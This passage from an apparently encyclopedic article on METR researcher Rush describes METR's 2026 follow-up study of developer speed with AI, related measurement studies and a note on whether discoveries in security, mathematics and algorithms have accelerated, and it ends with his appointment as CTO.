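Even so, the software engineer Sean Goedecke called the trial the best study of AI in engineering he had seen, and wanted to see it repeated with developers working on code they didn't know. Rush, who had expected a twofold speedup, told Fortune that people shouldn't "just take the obvious answer" when they could measure, because decisions about AI could have very large consequences.

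## What has Rush worked on since the trial?

Since the 2025 trial, Rush has worked on a second METR experiment on developers' productivity. The results suggested that AI was by then saving developers time, but so many of them avoided working without it that METR doesn't trust the numbers. Rush has also co-written a note on whether AI is speeding up discoveries, and he became METR's CTO in mid-2026.

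### The follow-up experiment

Within days of the 2025 paper's release, Rush, posting as narush, called its result a "point-in-time measurement" that a month of better models and tools might already have changed. METR began the new experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The report, by Becker and colleagues, lists Rush second among five contributors but doesn't describe their individual roles.

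The experiment had 57 developers, with a median of 10 years' experience. Ten came from the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. It paid them $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
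|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

On these estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take a returning developer 82 minutes with it and a new one 96. Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence of a speedup. The returning developers' result looks different from the 2025 one, since the two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%. But the returning group includes only ten of the original 16 developers, so the two results don't cover quite the same people.

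METR's bigger worry than chance was that the data left out the developers and tasks AI helped most. More developers than before turned down the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial felt torn when METR asked for help again, saying, "but also I really like using AI!" Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

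Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, and four ordinary tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it. AI halves the total time, from 40 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the big task out of the study, the totals are 20 hours and 18, and AI seems to save only 10%. Randomization can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

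METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI were the main reason for these gaps, though the lower pay probably contributed. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the slow tasks, the average time without AI was too short, which would again make AI look less useful.

Other problems could push the result either way. By late 2025 many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

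METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the speedup and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on conversations with developers, and the first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove a speedup either, since most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

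### Other attempts to measure the speedup

The February report listed other methods that METR might try, including questionnaires, records of AI use and experiments in which everyone does the same task. METR had published a first study of such records a week earlier, and results from the other two methods came later.

In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng of METR used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. These figures are best read as upper limits. People tend to give Claude Code the work it does well, so transcripts probably have the opposite bias from the experiment.

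METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The survey report (2026) also distinguishes value from speed, because people with AI may take on quick jobs they wouldn't have bothered with before.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In one of its examples, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. A developer who used to write five documents and one pull request in 10 hours can do the same work with AI in 6 hours, which is 1.7 times as fast. But the developer may now prefer to write one document and five pull requests. That also takes 6 hours with AI but would have taken 26 without it, a speedup of 4.3 times. Both calculations are correct, and METR treats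 them as lower and upper bounds on the gain in value.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, avoids the selection of tasks. Every participant had eight hours to make the same script for training a language model run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot can't replace the 2025 figure, because it compares one model with another.

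### The note on discoveries

In August 2026, Rush and Tom Cunningham, another contributor to the follow-up experiment, asked a broader question in METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026): were discoveries coming faster across whole fields, whether or not they involved AI? They looked at whole fields because companies often announce that AI has discovered something, but it is hard to judge how much each announcement matters. Their approach also includes discoveries that people made with AI's help but didn't credit to it.

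They gathered 22 public records and plotted each over time. Some count events, such as security flaws reported or problems solved, and others track the best result so far. If AI is speeding up a field, its line should get steeper, and they marked January 2026 as roughly when this might become visible. A chess program that had gained 50 rating points every year and gained 50 more in 2026 would show no acceleration, even if AI suggested some of the improvements.

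Cunningham and Rush describe their conclusions as "very loose observations" and report no statistical test. AI agents collected and analyzed all the data. The two authors checked the results but warn that mistakes probably remain. The note belongs to a series that METR describes on its *Notes* page as rough and unpolished.

#### Security flaws

Reports of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit, changed most sharply. The second-to-last column of the table below compares the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 count.

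| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Pace against 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Counts in two databases that cover software in general also rose. Problems credited to AI account for much of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source networking tools, but for little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. The people who found problems in those two may have used AI without saying so, or they may have searched harder. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more fixes as AI helps defenders find problems.

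Many of the new flaws are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But reports of more serious flaws also rose, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may narrow, since attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

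#### Mathematics

Cunningham and Rush thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but found it much harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, the site where mathematicians post new papers, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The pair rightly don't treat this as a count of discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found no sign that individual arXiv papers contained more results than before, and a count of theorems would still be a poor measure of their importance.

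Lists of famous open problems avoid some of this trouble, because mathematicians chose the problems before AI could solve them. In 2026 AI helped settle two problems and half of another on the five lists that Cunningham and Rush checked. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable refuted in three or more dimensions. The other problem and the half-settled one came from Ben Green's list of 100, where mathematicians had previously settled just under two a year.

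People also solved one of Green's problems in the same period, so the list had three full or partial solutions in about eight months. That is faster than before, but the difference could be due to chance. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, an eight-month period would have three or more about one time in eight.

Paul Erdős left far more problems, and the rate of solutions to those does seem to have increased. But the dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons Cunningham and Rush couldn't explain.

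They judged the seven Millennium Prize Problems too few to show a trend, with only one listed as solved in August 2026. Counting solved problems also ignores their importance, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, counts the same as a solution to a minor Erdős problem. The note's method can therefore miss a large change in what AI contributes.

#### Algorithms

Cunningham and Rush expected to see faster progress in algorithms but didn't find it. They followed seven records, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply large matrices.

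Stockfish is the clearest case because every new version plays 20,000 games against the same old opponent on the same machine, so only better software can raise its rating. The rating has risen by about 50 points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace, and language models have been credited with only one small speed improvement. In the nanoGPT training contest, AI had been credited with five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Improvements in the contest became more regular after September 2025, and Cunningham and Rush thought uncredited AI use might be part of the reason.

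Some of the other records contain little information about 2026. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, has one speed measurement a year, and the latest was from 2025. The best bound for matrix multiplication dates from 2024, and the previous six improvements had taken more than a decade. A flat line in either record is weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

The difference between fields still needs explaining, especially since other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. Cunningham and Rush offered several possible reasons without choosing between them. AI may be better at some kinds of problem, or people may have spent much more on looking for security flaws. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model to find and fix them. Progress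 may also be easier to see in fields that keep better records.

Another possibility is that AI companies are finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three months later without individual authors listed, gives this some support. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate measures how fast the models improved and doesn't count discoveries, but it makes it more likely that public records miss some of the progress in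 AI research.

### Rush as CTO

A copy of METR's staff page from June 7, 2026 lists Rush as "Member of Technical Staff", and one from September 8 lists him as "CTO". He was probably promoted that summer, unless the page was updated late.

METR doesn't seem to have announced the appointment. Its *Updates* page, which it used to announce a new executive director in 2024, doesn't mention it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions a newly hired chief operating officer but no CTO. The staff page doesn't describe the job, and the rest of Rush's short biography stayed the same when his title changed.

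Rush has continued to do research as METR's CTO. In September 2026, he and four colleagues published a METR note on monitoring AI agents to make evaluations safer. CTOs usually oversee an organization's software and security, but METR hasn't said publicly whether Rush is responsible for Hawk, the platform on which it runs large numbers of AI evaluations, or for the public systems that attackers probed in 2026.
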